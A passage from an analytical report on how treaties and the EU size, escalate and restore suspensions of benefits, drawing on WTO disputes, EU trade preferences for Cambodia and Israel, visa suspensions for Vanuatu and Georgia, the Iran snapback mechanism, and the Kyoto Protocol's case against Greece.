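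The WTO's timetable further weakens deterrence, because members can suspend concessions only after the deadline for compliance and get nothing for earlier losses. Under the rules, a case with an appeal should take up to 12 months from the panel's creation. The guideline for the "reasonable period" to comply is at most another 15 months, and arbitration can add two. A member could break a rule for 29 months after the panel's creation, then stop, and lose no concessions. If it continued for four years, it would face an equivalent cut for only the last 19 months.

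Tijmes finds in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations* that WTO arbitrators treat inducing compliance as the general purpose of suspension, but have usually ranked rebalancing higher when setting its level. One argument for this approach is that it prevents a member from using a minor legal victory as an excuse for large new trade barriers. Another is that it lets a government that cannot repeal a popular law stay in the organisation and accept the loss of some trade benefits instead.

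The WTO has a tougher standard for subsidies that it prohibits outright. In 2002 arbitrators allowed the EU to take countermeasures worth $4.04 billion a year against the United States, a figure based on the size of an American tax break for exporters. The EU began to impose duties in March 2004, and Congress repealed the tax break that October. This case differed from the beef case in more than the measure of proportionality, since the amount was about 35 times as large and American exporters had their own reasons to want a settlement. But the arbitrators would probably have reached a smaller figure if they had counted only the EU's lost trade.

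### Gravity of the breach: Cambodia's trade preferences

When the EU withdrew part of Cambodia's trade preferences in 2020, it based its decision on the gravity of the violation. Cambodia had no treaty right to these preferences. The EU grants them unilaterally under a scheme called Everything But Arms, which lets the least developed countries sell it everything except weapons duty-free, on conditions set in the EU's own regulation. The EU still followed a detailed procedure and had to choose the size of the cut.

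The regulation allows the European Commission to withdraw preferences on all products or only some, if a country seriously and systematically violates the principles of certain human rights and labour conventions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 12.2.2020* (2020) sets out what happened:

- On 11 February 2019 the Commission opened the procedure, citing four conventions.
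- It monitored Cambodia for six months, until 12 August. It sent a mission there in June and took written observations from 13 outside parties.
- It gave Cambodia a report on 12 November, and Cambodia replied a month later.
- On 12 February 2020 it adopted the cut, to begin six months later.

Cambodia therefore had 18 months between the opening of the procedure and the first duty.

The most serious finding concerned the main opposition party, the Cambodia National Rescue Party. In November 2017 the Supreme Court dissolved it and banned 118 of its senior officials from politics for five years. The party's 5,007 local councillors lost their posts. The following July the ruling party won all 125 seats in the National Assembly. Cambodia replied that the dissolution was a court decision in a sovereign state and that 20 parties had registered for the election.

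The seriousness of the violations determined whether the Commission would act, but it had little to do with how much the Commission withdrew. To choose the products, the Commission considered Cambodia's development needs, its need for more diverse exports, the effect on workers and industries, and the progress the government had made since the procedure began. It withdrew preferences from all sugar and travel goods and from selected garments and footwear. According to WorldECR's *Commission ‘partially withdraws’ Cambodia’s preferential access to the EU market*, these products made up about a fifth of the country's yearly exports to the EU, or €1 billion. Before the cut, €5.2 billion of its €5.4 billion in exports to the EU had entered under the scheme, EUbusiness reported. Only around 15 percent of apparel exports were directly affected, according to Just Style's *How will EU trade curb affect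 Cambodia's apparel industry*.

The choice of sugar is puzzling. The European Commission withdrew the preferences for all sugar even though it had credited Cambodia with "tangible progress" on labour rights and on land disputes in the sugar sector, according to its *Cambodia loses duty-free access to the EU market over human rights concerns*.

### What the cut did in Cambodia

*EU to Hit Cambodian Exports Worth $1 Billion with Tariffs*, published by Cambodianess, reports early estimates that duties of about 12 percent would cost €120 million a year. Cambodia's finance ministry had said the government had reserved about $3 billion to cope with a suspension, which would have covered the estimated duties for more than 20 years.

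The effect of the withdrawal is hard to measure because the pandemic disrupted Cambodian exports in the same months. *The European Union's withdrawal of trade preferences for Cambodia* (2022) compares EU imports of the products that lost their preferences with imports of those that kept them, so a shock that affected both groups equally does not distort the result. Imports of the affected goods jumped in July 2020, apparently because buyers hurried shipments in before the duties began, and then fell significantly. The effects differed between knitted garments, woven garments and footwear. This is good evidence that a partial cut can reduce trade, and that advance notice lets the recipient delay some of the loss.

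The evidence on workers is weaker. In December 2019, before the Commission adopted its partial cut, the International Monetary Fund warned that losing the preferences would reduce exports to the EU by about 13 percent. Another estimate was that nearly 225,000 garment workers and more than 20,000 footwear workers would lose their jobs. Jobs disappeared in 2020, but The Cambodia Daily's *Cambodia between COVID-19 and EBA withdrawal* attributes the early losses to the pandemic. The forecasts therefore don't show how the smaller cut affected employment.

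The government made some concessions while the threat was pending. Besides the progress on land and labour, it released the opposition leader, Kem Sokha, from judicial supervision two days before the Commission delivered its report. He remained banned from politics, and the government did not reinstate his party. In 2023 a court sentenced him to 27 years of house arrest, and the ruling party won 120 of the 125 seats in an election from which the authorities had barred its main rival. The threat may have helped to win concessions that were easy for the government to make. The cut did not persuade it to risk losing power by letting the opposition compete freely, and a total withdrawal might not have either.

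### The EU–Israel proposal

Israel's trade preferences do come from a treaty, the EU–Israel Association Agreement, which has applied since 2000. Its essential elements clause is much like the Cotonou Agreement's and has a similar exception for special urgency.

On 17 September 2025 the European Commission used this clause to propose suspending the core trade provisions. It held that Israel had breached the essential element through its military operations in Gaza, its blockade of humanitarian aid and its settlement plans in the West Bank (European Commission, *Commission proposes suspension of trade concessions with Israel*, 2025). The *Proposal for a Council Decision on the suspension of certain trade-related provisions* (European Commission, 2025) covers goods, services, public procurement, competition and intellectual property. It calls the cut proportionate but includes no impact assessment,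 so readers cannot tell why this amount is right.

Suspension would affect trade in goods less than the list of suspended provisions suggests. Most Israeli exports already enter the EU on the standard terms it gives all WTO members, often duty-free, and less than 37 percent benefit from the agreement. In the European Commission's *EC press conference by High Representative / Vice-President Kaja Kallas*, trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said these exports would face up to €227 million a year in duties. European exports to Israel could face up to €574 million, two and a half times as much.

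| | Cambodia, 2020 | Israel, proposed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly exports to the EU | €5.4 billion | €15.9 billion |
| Exports losing preferences | About €1 billion | About €5.8 billion |
| Estimated yearly duties | €120 million | Up to €227 million |
| Duties as a share of all exports to the EU | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Who decides | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | The Council, by qualified majority |
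| Outcome | In effect from August 2020 | Not adopted by November 2026 |

Duties are only a rough measure of what a recipient loses. The EU collects them from its own importers, and the exporting country loses when those importers buy less or demand lower prices. But the comparison shows that the seriousness of the violations explains little about the size of either cut. The Commission accused Israel of violations in a war that had killed tens of thousands of civilians, yet it proposed a smaller burden, relative to exports, than it had placed on Cambodia for dismantling its political opposition.

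At the press conference, a journalist asked why such a modest sum would change Israel's behaviour in Gaza. Šefčovič accepted the numbers and said the context of the decision was "very political". Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said the aim was to press the Israeli government to change course without punishing Israelis.

A partial suspension needs a qualified majority and a full one needs unanimity, as under Cotonou. A qualified majority is now at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany and Italy together have almost a third of the population, so they need only a few smaller allies to block a partial suspension. Several Agence Europe sources said Italy might follow if Germany changed its position.

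Supporters of suspension argue mainly that credibility is at stake. In April 2026 Spain, Ireland and Slovenia asked the EU to defend its founding values, citing violations of the ceasefire in Gaza, insufficient aid and settler violence in the West Bank. They won over too few of the other foreign ministers for either a full or a partial suspension (Murray, *EU ministers reject calls to suspend Israeli trade agreement over 'war crimes'*, 2026). Germany's foreign minister preferred "critical, constructive dialogue with Israel", while Belgium's wanted a change of policy but thought full suspension was probably out of reach (Cyprus Mail, *EU divided on suspension of Israel pact as Spain pushes for action*, 2026). Israel's foreign minister had called the Commission's proposals "morally and politically distorted" and warned that Israel would respond in kind.

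France and Sweden then suggested a narrower measure, tariffs on goods from Israeli settlements in the occupied territories, which the EU does not regard as covered by the agreement. In June ministers again failed to agree on sanctions but asked the Commission for proposals on settlement trade, according to Murray (2026), in *EU foreign ministers fail to agree sanctions against Israel over Gaza genocide*. Kallas said on 13 July that a complete ban had the most support among the options, as reported in Euronews' *Full ban on settlement trade gets ‘most' EU support, Kallas says* (2026). By 23 July the member states' ambassadors had found no majority for any option, according to Euronews' *EU struggling to find path to sanctioning Israeli settlements* (2026).

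In September António Costa, the president of the European Council, said that agreement on trade sanctions was still difficult because member states had "different histories and cultures". NewsIreland.EU's *Israel sanctions 'difficult' says European Council president* (2026) names Germany and Austria as strongly resistant. On 12 November campaigners submitted a petition for full suspension with 1,117,104 validated signatures. According to The Brussels Times' *EU faces pressure to suspend Israel trade deal after landmark petition* (2026), the Commission must reply by 12 May 2027, but it does not have to propose a suspension.

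Providers are often more willing to make a small cut than a large one, but in Israel's case governments objected to restricting research grants, imposing tariffs and banning settlement goods. The disagreement was about whether to penalise Israel at all, so proposing a smaller penalty did not resolve it.

### Rules for sizing a cut

These cases support six rules:

1. **Estimate the recipient's actual loss.** The value of the trade or aid that a cut covers can be very misleading. In Israel's case, €5.8 billion of exports came down to €227 million in duties, before anyone had looked for other customers.
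2. **Treat measurable harm as the minimum.** A smaller cut leaves the injured party short, and a ceiling at the same level lets a rich violator buy its way out. If the breach has not yet injured anyone, an equivalent cut would be zero, so the cut needs another basis, such as the violator's likely gain.
3. **Put grades of breach and sizes of cut in the treaty.** Gravity has no natural unit. Without a schedule, the provider will fall back on whatever is convenient or legally easy.
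4. **Begin near the breach, unless the cut would hurt the provider more than the recipient.** Antigua needed to reach intellectual property because it could not afford to restrict American services.
5. **Limit stockpiling during the notice period.** Cambodia's customers used theirs to bring in extra goods. A provider could cap deliveries at their usual level from the day it announces a cut.
6. **Let the cut go ahead unless enough members vote to stop it.** The WTO authorises suspension unless there is a consensus against it, and the Cambodian cut took effect because neither the Parliament nor the Council objected. The Israeli proposal needed a majority in favour and was still waiting for one 14 months later. Automatic cuts are safe only if someone other than the provider can check the amount first, as WTO arbitrators do within a fixed time.

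## Moving from one step to the next

A small first cut in benefits is a weak threat unless the recipient expects a larger one to follow. Drafters have to specify whether the next step is automatic or requires a decision, what vote that decision needs, and how long each step lasts.

### Help before punishment

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, left all three points open. Their *Indicative list of measures*, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes, contains three kinds of response to non-compliance:

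- assistance, such as money, technology, training and help with collecting data;
- cautions;
- suspension of specific rights and privileges, for example in trade, technology transfer or access to the protocol's funding.

The parties do not have to take these steps in order. A suspension need not have a time limit, but it must comply with the general law on suspending treaties.

A member can also start the procedure against itself. According to UNEP, if it concludes that it cannot comply despite genuine efforts, it may write to the protocol's secretariat to explain why. Russia in effect did this in 1995. Industrialised members had to stop making CFCs, which were common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the start of 1996, and Russia warned that its economic crisis would make it miss the deadline. That December the other parties recommended international funding for Russia, made the money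 depend on its reporting and progress, and restricted its exports of the chemicals. They adopted the decision even though Russia objected to the export limits. Foreign donors later helped pay to close the factories, and Russia stopped production at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

Besides being lenient, starting with help gives the other parties something to withhold later. But a state might exaggerate its difficulties to get the money. The approach suits a government that wants to comply but can't afford to, and it would do little about one that profits from the violation. Some newer environmental treaties rely on help even more than the Montreal Protocol does. Their procedures are based on helping members comply, and they rule out any far-reaching suspension of rights, according to *New generation of environmental noncompliance procedures and the question of legitimacy*.

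### Vanuatu: three steps in 33 months

The EU's withdrawal of visa-free travel from Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, is a rare example of a provider going through every step of a graduated suspension. In May 2015 the two sides signed an agreement that let citizens of each visit the other for up to 90 days without a visa. Three days earlier, Vanuatu had begun selling citizenship to foreign investors. A buyer from a country whose citizens need visas could therefore enter Europe without the usual security checks.

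EU Monitor's *Decision 2022/2198* (2022) records the EU's complaints that Vanuatu had naturalised people who appeared in Interpol databases, required no residence, processed applications very quickly and did not systematically exchange information with applicants' home countries. The EU warned Vanuatu that it might bring back visa requirements, found the government's explanations insufficient, and began to suspend the visa exemption.

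| Start | Trigger | Who needed a visa | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2022 | Sale of citizenship without adequate checks | Holders of ordinary passports issued since 25 May 2015 | 9 months |
| 4 February 2023 | Same problems, and no meaningful engagement in talks | All citizens | 18 months, later extended by 6 |
| 3 February 2025 | No satisfactory proof that reforms were working | All citizens | No end date |

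EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)366* (2024) notes that the first step also covered people who had not bought their passports, because purchased passports looked the same as any others. The EU Council partially suspended the agreement with Vanuatu on 3 March 2022. The exemption was also in the EU's own law, so the European Commission had to suspend it there too. Both bodies acted again in late 2022, this time extending the suspension to all citizens of Vanuatu.

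Vanuatu changed its citizenship law in March 2023, a month after the second step began. The police, the immigration service and a financial intelligence unit took over the screening of applicants and searched Interpol's databases. *Regulation (EU) 2025/11* (2025) found these changes insufficient. Applicants still did not have to live in Vanuatu, visit it or attend an interview. Screening took at most 14 days, or 30 with an extension, and officials had no adequate way to verify foreign documents. Vanuatu rejected 27 of the 1,988 applications it received in 2022 and 2023. It had no system for rechecking the more than 10,000 passports issued before the reform, and a commission of inquiry it set up in February 2023 still had no end date 14 months later.

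The last step needed new legislation. Parliament approved it by 627 votes to 6, with 37 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Amending Regulation (EU) 2018/1806 as regards Vanuatu* (2024). The Council of the EU (2024) agreed on 12 December. The law took effect on 3 February 2025, the day the temporary suspension ran out, so visa-free travel never resumed. Paulo Cunha, who steered the law through Parliament, called it the EU's first removal of a country from the visa-free list, as reported in IMI Daily's *EU Parliament Votes to Permanently End Vanuatu’s Schengen Visa Waiver*.

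The first step already provided most of the protection, since it required a visa from May 2022 for anyone who had bought citizenship under the schemes. The second step mainly added citizens with older passports, nearly all of which would have expired by mid-2025 anyway, because a passport usually lasts ten years at most. The later steps were meant to put pressure on the government, but they did not end the sales. In 2023, when new passports no longer gave visa-free access to Europe, Vanuatu still received 519 applications from Chinese citizens and 237 from Russians, who presumably wanted a second passport for other reasons.

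The case shows that a provider can keep moving to the next step when it has very little to lose by doing so. Vanuatu is small and far away and had no obvious supporter among the EU governments, so the near-unanimous vote is weak evidence that the same procedure would run as smoothly against a larger partner.

### Georgia and the revised rules

Georgia's citizens have been able to visit the EU without visas since 2017. In 2024 Georgia's government adopted a law on foreign influence that the Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts, found incompatible with freedom of expression and association. That November the government announced that it would not seek to open EU membership talks until 2028, and the authorities met the resulting protests with violence and arbitrary arrests. EU sanctions on the officials responsible required unanimity, and Hungary and Slovakia blocked them. The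 other governments instead suspended part of the visa agreement with Georgia, because that required only a qualified majority.

On 27 January 2025 the Council suspended the provisions that exempted holders of Georgian diplomatic, service and official passports from visas. These officials were also to lose the lower fees, faster processing and lighter paperwork that the agreement had given them, according to the European Commission (2024). But EU law still left each member state free to decide whether to require visas from them. By March 2026, 19 member states required them, as JAMnews reported in *Visa-free travel to EU for holders of Georgian diplomatic passports officially revoked*.

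Meanwhile the EU rewrote its general rules on suspending visa-free travel. The European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2025/2441* (2025) in November, and it took effect at the end of December. The ladder now works as follows:

1. The Commission must suspend the exemption for 12 months, for certain categories of citizens, if it decides that this is necessary. It must also do so if a simple majority of member states reports one of most of the permitted grounds.
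2. If the problem persists, the Commission must adopt a further suspension of 24 months, normally for all citizens. This takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months.
3. Parliament and the Council can then remove the country from the visa-free list by legislation. The Commission can extend the suspension for up to 24 more months while they do so.

The EU also made the first step easier to reach. Several triggers are increases in numbers, such as refused entries or unfounded asylum applications, and the usual threshold fell from 50 percent to 30 percent. Selling citizenship to people with no genuine link to the country is now a ground for suspension in itself, so in a case like Vanuatu's the EU would no longer need to show that the sales threatened its security. The first two suspensions used to last nine and 18 months, according to Ukrainian News' *EU Council agrees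 on new rules for fast track visa waiver*.

Longer steps are not necessarily harsher. A country could now spend five years under temporary suspensions before it loses its place on the list, compared with 33 months for Vanuatu. The EU says it wants to leave enough time for talks, which take place during the suspension, whereas consultations under Article 96 of the Cotonou Agreement normally came before it.

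Different rules apply to human rights cases. Only the Commission may start a suspension on the ground that relations have deteriorated, and it should first target people in positions of responsibility. At the second step, it may again limit the suspension to certain groups.

The European Commission applied the new rules to Georgia on 6 March 2026. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/496* (2026) suspends visa-free travel for 12 months for holders of the three kinds of official passport and bars member states from making new exceptions for them. If nothing changes, the Commission can extend the suspension by 24 months and widen it to the whole population, and Georgia could eventually lose its place on the visa-free list. The two sides planned a technical meeting for 11 June as part of the required dialogue, according to The Messenger's *European Commission to Hold June 11 Meeting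 With Georgian Officials* (2026).

In early December the Commission was preparing to prolong the restrictions, as Euronews reported in *EU to extend visa restrictions on Georgian officials until 2029* (2026). It must adopt the next act by early January, two months before the current one expires. The plan lengthens the suspension without widening it to ordinary Georgians. The EU has limited Georgia's suspension to officials for nearly two years, whereas Vanuatu's whole population lost visa-free travel nine months after the first step.

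Sparing the public is reasonable when the complaint is that a government mistreats its own people. But the officials lose little more than the convenience of travelling without applying first. Widening the suspension would also affect the protesters the EU wants to support, and the threat to widen it is hard to believe if the EU would rather not carry it out.

### Snapback in the Iran nuclear deal

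A provider can avoid repeated votes by reversing the vote in advance. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, also contained a way to bring them all back, known as snapback:

1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another.
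2. The Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council has not adopted the resolution within 30 days of the notice, the earlier sanctions return.

Ordinarily, a Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Russia or China could therefore have blocked a resolution to impose new sanctions. Under snapback, the only resolution to vote on was one to continue Iran's sanctions relief, so any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing it.

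UN sanctions on Iran return automatically only after a state with the right to give notice decides to do so, although JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* describes the return simply as automatic. In August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, the United States tried to start the procedure. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members rejected its claim that it was still a participant, and the Council took no steps to restore the sanctions.

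Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. Their option to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October, ten years after the deal took effect. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran gave inspectors access, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the UN's record. The resolution had too few votes to pass, even without a veto. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the deadline to 18 April 2026, described in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time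 on 27 September, the time reported beforehand in The Star's *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025).

Drafters can make the legal part of a step automatic, but they can't make an unwilling country enforce it, for example by having customs officers search ships. Russia and its allies argued that the Europeans had broken their own obligations under the Iran deal and so had no right to use snapback. According to The National's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* (2025), one analyst expected some countries to enforce the sanctions and others to reject them. She added that this might be stabilising, because Iran would have less reason to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if it and its partners did not recognise the sanctions.

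### Iran's own ladder

Iran had also been escalating. After the United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, Iran kept to the deal's limits for a year, then dropped them one at a time, roughly every 60 days.

| Date | Limit that Iran stopped observing |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water |
| July 2019 | Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent |
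| September 2019 | Research and development on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium |
| November 2019 | No enrichment at Fordow, an underground site |
| January 2020 | Number of centrifuges |

These steps had most of the parts of a suspension ladder, with Iran's restraint as the benefit and the Europeans as the recipients. Iran named its trigger, the loss of the economic benefits it had been promised. It gave the remaining parties 60 days to protect its oil sales and banking before each new step, and said it would return to the limits if it got those economic benefits back. It also had a legal argument, because the deal allowed a party with an unresolved complaint to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".

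Iran gained little by suspending its commitments in steps. France explored a $15 billion line of credit in 2019, but this depended on American approval and never materialised. In 2021 Iran went further by enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and reducing inspectors' access. Iran could reverse the enrichment by shipping out or diluting its uranium, but it would keep what it had learned about better centrifuges.

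The Europeans had no penalty of similar size to respond with. Snapback restored all UN sanctions together, and they could use it only once, so it was out of proportion to an extra hundred kilograms of uranium. They started the deal's internal dispute procedure in January 2020 but waited more than five years before going to the Security Council. They waited partly because they lacked a smaller penalty, but also because they wanted to save the deal and accepted that the United States had left it first. Iran could be fairly confident that no single step would bring the sanctions back.

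### Automatic and discretionary steps

Few real ladders are wholly automatic or wholly discretionary. The main difference is what happens if the parties fail to agree.

| Rule | What it takes to move up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive vote | Enough votes in favour | The EU's proposal on Israeli trade |
| No objection | A proposal, and no successful vote against it | The second step of the EU's visa rules |
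| Reversed veto | Notice from one participant, unless the Council votes to keep the relief | Iran snapback |

Requiring a vote at each step weakens graduated suspension more than it may seem to, because a step can happen only if its own vote and all the earlier ones pass. Suppose a treaty cuts a recipient's benefits by 20 percent in the first year, 50 percent in the second and 100 percent in the third. With benefits worth 100 a year and the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, the recipient loses 131 over the three years if every step follows automatically. If each step instead needs a vote with a 70 percent chance of passing, and a failed vote freezes the cut at its current level, the expected loss falls to 69 and the chance of reaching the third step is only 34 percent.

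An honest state would also lose 131 on the automatic ladder after a false alarm, but a review that cleared it at the end of the first year would reduce the loss to 18 without weakening the threat to a real violator. Automatic steps therefore depend on a quick, independent way to correct mistakes. Requiring a vote at every step also protects honest states, but it gives the same protection to violators with influential allies.

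The objection to automatic steps is that they go ahead regardless of events. In early September 2025, after the Europeans had given notice, Iran and the IAEA reached an arrangement on practical cooperation. Pakistan argued that this was a reason for the Council to buy more time, according to the UN's record. Britain's envoy answered that there was no clear path to a swift diplomatic solution. Perhaps a longer delay would have produced one, though Iran might not have reached even that arrangement without a deadline. The procedure was not completely rigid, since the Council could have delayed the return of sanctions if the supporters of delay had found the votes.

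A reversed veto has its own danger, because one state can restore every penalty based on its own reading of the facts. That may be acceptable if the trigger is something anyone can check, such as a missed deadline or an inspector being refused entry. But deciding whether a government has committed "grave violations" takes judgement, and a body other than the accuser should decide before the countdown to restoring penalties begins. The EU's second step has a similar weakness, because the Commission must extend a suspension if the circumstances persist but also decides whether they do.

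The majority required matters most for the final step. If that step needs unanimity, as full suspension did under the Lomé voting rule, one loyal ally of the state facing suspension can block it. Under a no-objection rule, that ally would need others to join it in blocking the step.

Any of these rules can fail if a cut's duration is badly chosen. If a cut lapses unless the provider renews it, the recipient's friends can restore the benefit by blocking one renewal. If the cut lasts until a vote ends it, those friends need a majority, but an outdated penalty may survive for years. The Vanuatu timetable avoided the first problem by having each step begin as the previous one ended. Each step should also be short enough that the next one can still affect the outcome, which may mean days in an AI agreement.

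### How a state can exploit the gaps

The simplest way to stay below a threshold is to grow slowly. The EU's visa rules normally treat a rise of more than 30 percent over the same period in the previous year as substantial. If refused entries from one country rose by 25 percent a year, they would never cross that threshold, but after three years they would be 95 percent higher. The Commission may apply a lower threshold if it gives reasons, and a treaty could avoid the problem by measuring every increase from a fixed starting year. Successive violations such as Iran's should likewise be counted together, so that the response depends on how far the state has moved from the original limit.

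Gaps in coverage are just as useful. During the first step against Georgia, an official who needed a visa for one member state could still have flown to another that did not require one. The 2026 regulation closed that route, but officials may also hold ordinary passports, which still allow visa-free travel. The Commission has said that they must use their official passports on official trips and may otherwise face an entry ban, according to Reuters' *EU halts visa-free travel for Georgian officials* (2026). They can apparently still take private trips without a visa.

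A recipient can also use the time between steps to offer partial reforms. Vanuatu changed its law, set up an inquiry and attended four meetings with the Commission between February 2023 and April 2024, while still selling passports. Such reforms may be sincere, and a provider that ignores them gives the recipient no reason to continue them. The EU handled this fairly well by continuing to talk and asking for evidence that the new checks worked, without pausing the process while it waited.

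## Restoring suspended benefits

By the time a provider suspends a benefit, the threat of suspension has already failed to prevent a violation. The suspension can still change what the recipient does next, but only if the recipient believes that complying will restore the benefit. If it expects the suspension to continue whatever it does, complying means accepting the agreement's restrictions for nothing in return.

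In the 1990s, the UN Security Council said it would end its ban on Iraqi exports once it agreed that Iraq had disarmed. But in 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, rejected the view that disarmament would be enough, and the United States could veto any decision that Iraq had met the condition. The prospect of resuming exports then gave Iraq's government little reason to cooperate with inspectors.

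The earlier model of deterrence can be adapted to show how much doubt matters. Let V be the present value of the suspended benefits and C the cost of complying. The provider restores the benefits with probability r if the recipient complies, and with probability u if it does not, perhaps because the recipient's friends block a renewal. Compliance pays when

C ≤ (r − u)·V.

Suppose a recipient stands to lose 50 a year for four more years, which is worth 155 today at the discount factor used earlier, and complying would cost it 80. If the chance of restoration is 0.9 when it complies (r) and 0.2 when it doesn't (u), complying is worth 108 to it, so it complies. If r falls to 0.5, complying is worth only 46 and it holds out. It also holds out if r stays at 0.9 but restoration takes a year, because only three years of benefits are left to regain and complying is worth 77. Restoring benefits that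 the recipient hasn't earned weakens the incentive as much as refusing to restore earned ones, since the incentive depends on the difference between r and u.

### Four choices for drafters

Drafters first have to decide when to set the conditions for restoring benefits. A treaty can hardly list the repairs for every possible breach, so the specific list usually has to wait until the provider suspends a benefit. Leaving the list open after that is risky, because a recipient's first concession shows how much it needs the benefit and tempts the provider to ask for more. The treaty can prevent this by requiring the suspension decision to list every condition.

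The second choice is whether benefits return in stages or all at once. Suppose a government values the suspended benefits at 150, and the provider wants three reforms that the government counts as losses of 10, 20 and 90. The third loss is the largest because that reform would let prosecutors investigate ministers. If all the benefits return at the end, the government makes all three reforms, because the total loss of 120 is less than 150. If a third of the benefits returns after each reform, the government gains 50 each time, so it makes the first two reforms and stops. But if the benefits are worth only 100, the all-at-once offer produces no reform, while the staged offer still produces two. The provider can do better than either by attaching most of the benefits to the hardest reform. When the benefits are worth 150, returning 15, 25 and 110 after the respective reforms would make all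 three worthwhile.

Drafters must also choose who certifies compliance. A provider that certifies it alone may withhold certification for reasons unrelated to the breach, or grant it too easily because it needs the recipient's vote on something else. Technical staff are better able to judge whether a repaired system works, but governments may be unwilling to let them forgive a grave violation. One compromise is for technical staff to certify compliance and a political body to decide whether to restore benefits.

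The last choice is whether a suspension lapses unless someone renews it. A review at a fixed date guards against a suspension that ends too easily or outlasts the breach, particularly if the benefit returns unless the reviewing body finds that the breach continues.

### Greece under the Kyoto Protocol

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol came close to this last arrangement. Industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions, which they could meet partly by trading emission rights or paying for cuts abroad. To use these options, a country needed a reliable national system for estimating its emissions. This duty was closely tied to the benefit, since a country that miscounted might sell rights it needed itself.

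A ten-member Enforcement Branch handled violations as follows:

1. A team of expert reviewers reported a problem with a country's system.
2. The branch heard the country, made a preliminary finding and then a final decision. If it found a violation, it suspended the country's eligibility to trade.
3. The country had three months to submit a plan that explained the causes, the remedies and a timetable of no more than a year.
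4. The country could ask for reinstatement through a review team or directly from the branch.
5. If the reviewers reported that the problem was solved, the branch had to reinstate the country unless it considered that the problem remained.

Greece was the first country to lose its eligibility. It had hired the National Observatory of Athens to monitor its emissions, but the contract expired in early 2007 and the environment ministry did nothing to keep the work going, according to Energia.gr's *Greece Forgot About Kyoto for a Full Year*. In February 2008 the Enforcement Branch invited four experts to advise it, and Greece asked for a hearing. Two of the four had belonged to the team that reviewed Greece's initial report (UN climate convention, UNFCCC 2008), so they were partly assessing their own team's work.

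The branch suspended Greece on 17 April 2008. Greece submitted revised reports and plans in July and October, according to a case summary by InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties. On 7 October the branch asked for another version of the plan. Reviewers had meanwhile visited Greece, and published their report on 17 October. The branch restored full eligibility on 13 November, 24 days after it received the report (UNFCCC's *Decision under Paragraph 2 of Section X* (2008)). The suspension lasted just under seven months.

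Greece had little to gain from neglecting its records, and repairing the system was cheap compared with measures such as closing power stations. The case shows that a procedure can work quickly when the recipient has no strong reason to resist. Canada's case ended even sooner. The branch opened proceedings over Canada's registry of emission rights in the same month that it suspended Greece, as Reuters reported in *Greece suspended from UN Kyoto carbon trading*. Canada got the registry working, and the branch closed the case in June without suspending any benefits.

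Croatia took much longer to regain its eligibility because it disputed the rule. It wanted a higher emissions baseline, arguing that power stations elsewhere in Yugoslavia had supplied some of its electricity in 1990. The members of the parent climate convention had allowed this in 2006, but the Enforcement Branch held that the Protocol's own rules did not, and it suspended Croatia in November 2009. Croatia appealed to the Protocol's members, withdrew the appeal in August 2011 and regained its eligibility in February 2012. Reviewers can check on a visit whether an office is counting emissions, but not decide which baseline is lawful, so a restoration procedure also needs a quick way to settle legal disputes.

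### Hungary's EU funds

The EU's suspension of funds to Hungary was much larger, and the Hungarian government had more to lose by complying. A regulation in force since 2021 lets the EU withhold money from a member state whose breaches of the rule of law endanger the EU budget. The European Commission opened the procedure against Hungary in April 2022. Hungary promised 17 anti-corruption measures (Amnesty International Hungary, 2025).

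On 15 December 2022 the EU Council decided that these measures were not enough. It suspended 55 percent of the commitments, about €6.3 billion, in three programmes of cohesion funds, which mainly help poorer regions. It also barred new EU contracts with Hungary's public interest trusts, the foundations that ran many universities and had politicians on their boards. The breaches concerned public procurement, prosecutions, conflicts of interest, corruption and the trusts, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*.

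Other EU money was blocked under separate rules, each with its own conditions.

| Money | Amount | Main condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion commitments that the Council suspended | €6.3 billion | Anti-corruption measures | €4.2 billion released in October 2026, the rest expired |
| Other cohesion funds | €10.2 billion | Independent courts | Unblocked in December 2023 |
| Post-pandemic recovery fund | About €10 billion | 27 "super milestones" on corruption, courts and auditing | Partially cleared in November 2026 |
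| Cohesion funds moved to new priorities | €545 million | Academic freedom | Not payable while the condition remained unmet |

The last row shows how a provider can adjust a programme without restoring it. The Commission agreed to the Hungarian government's request to redirect the €545 million but said it would not pay the money, according to Euronews' *EU to release €545 million of frozen funds for Hungary*.

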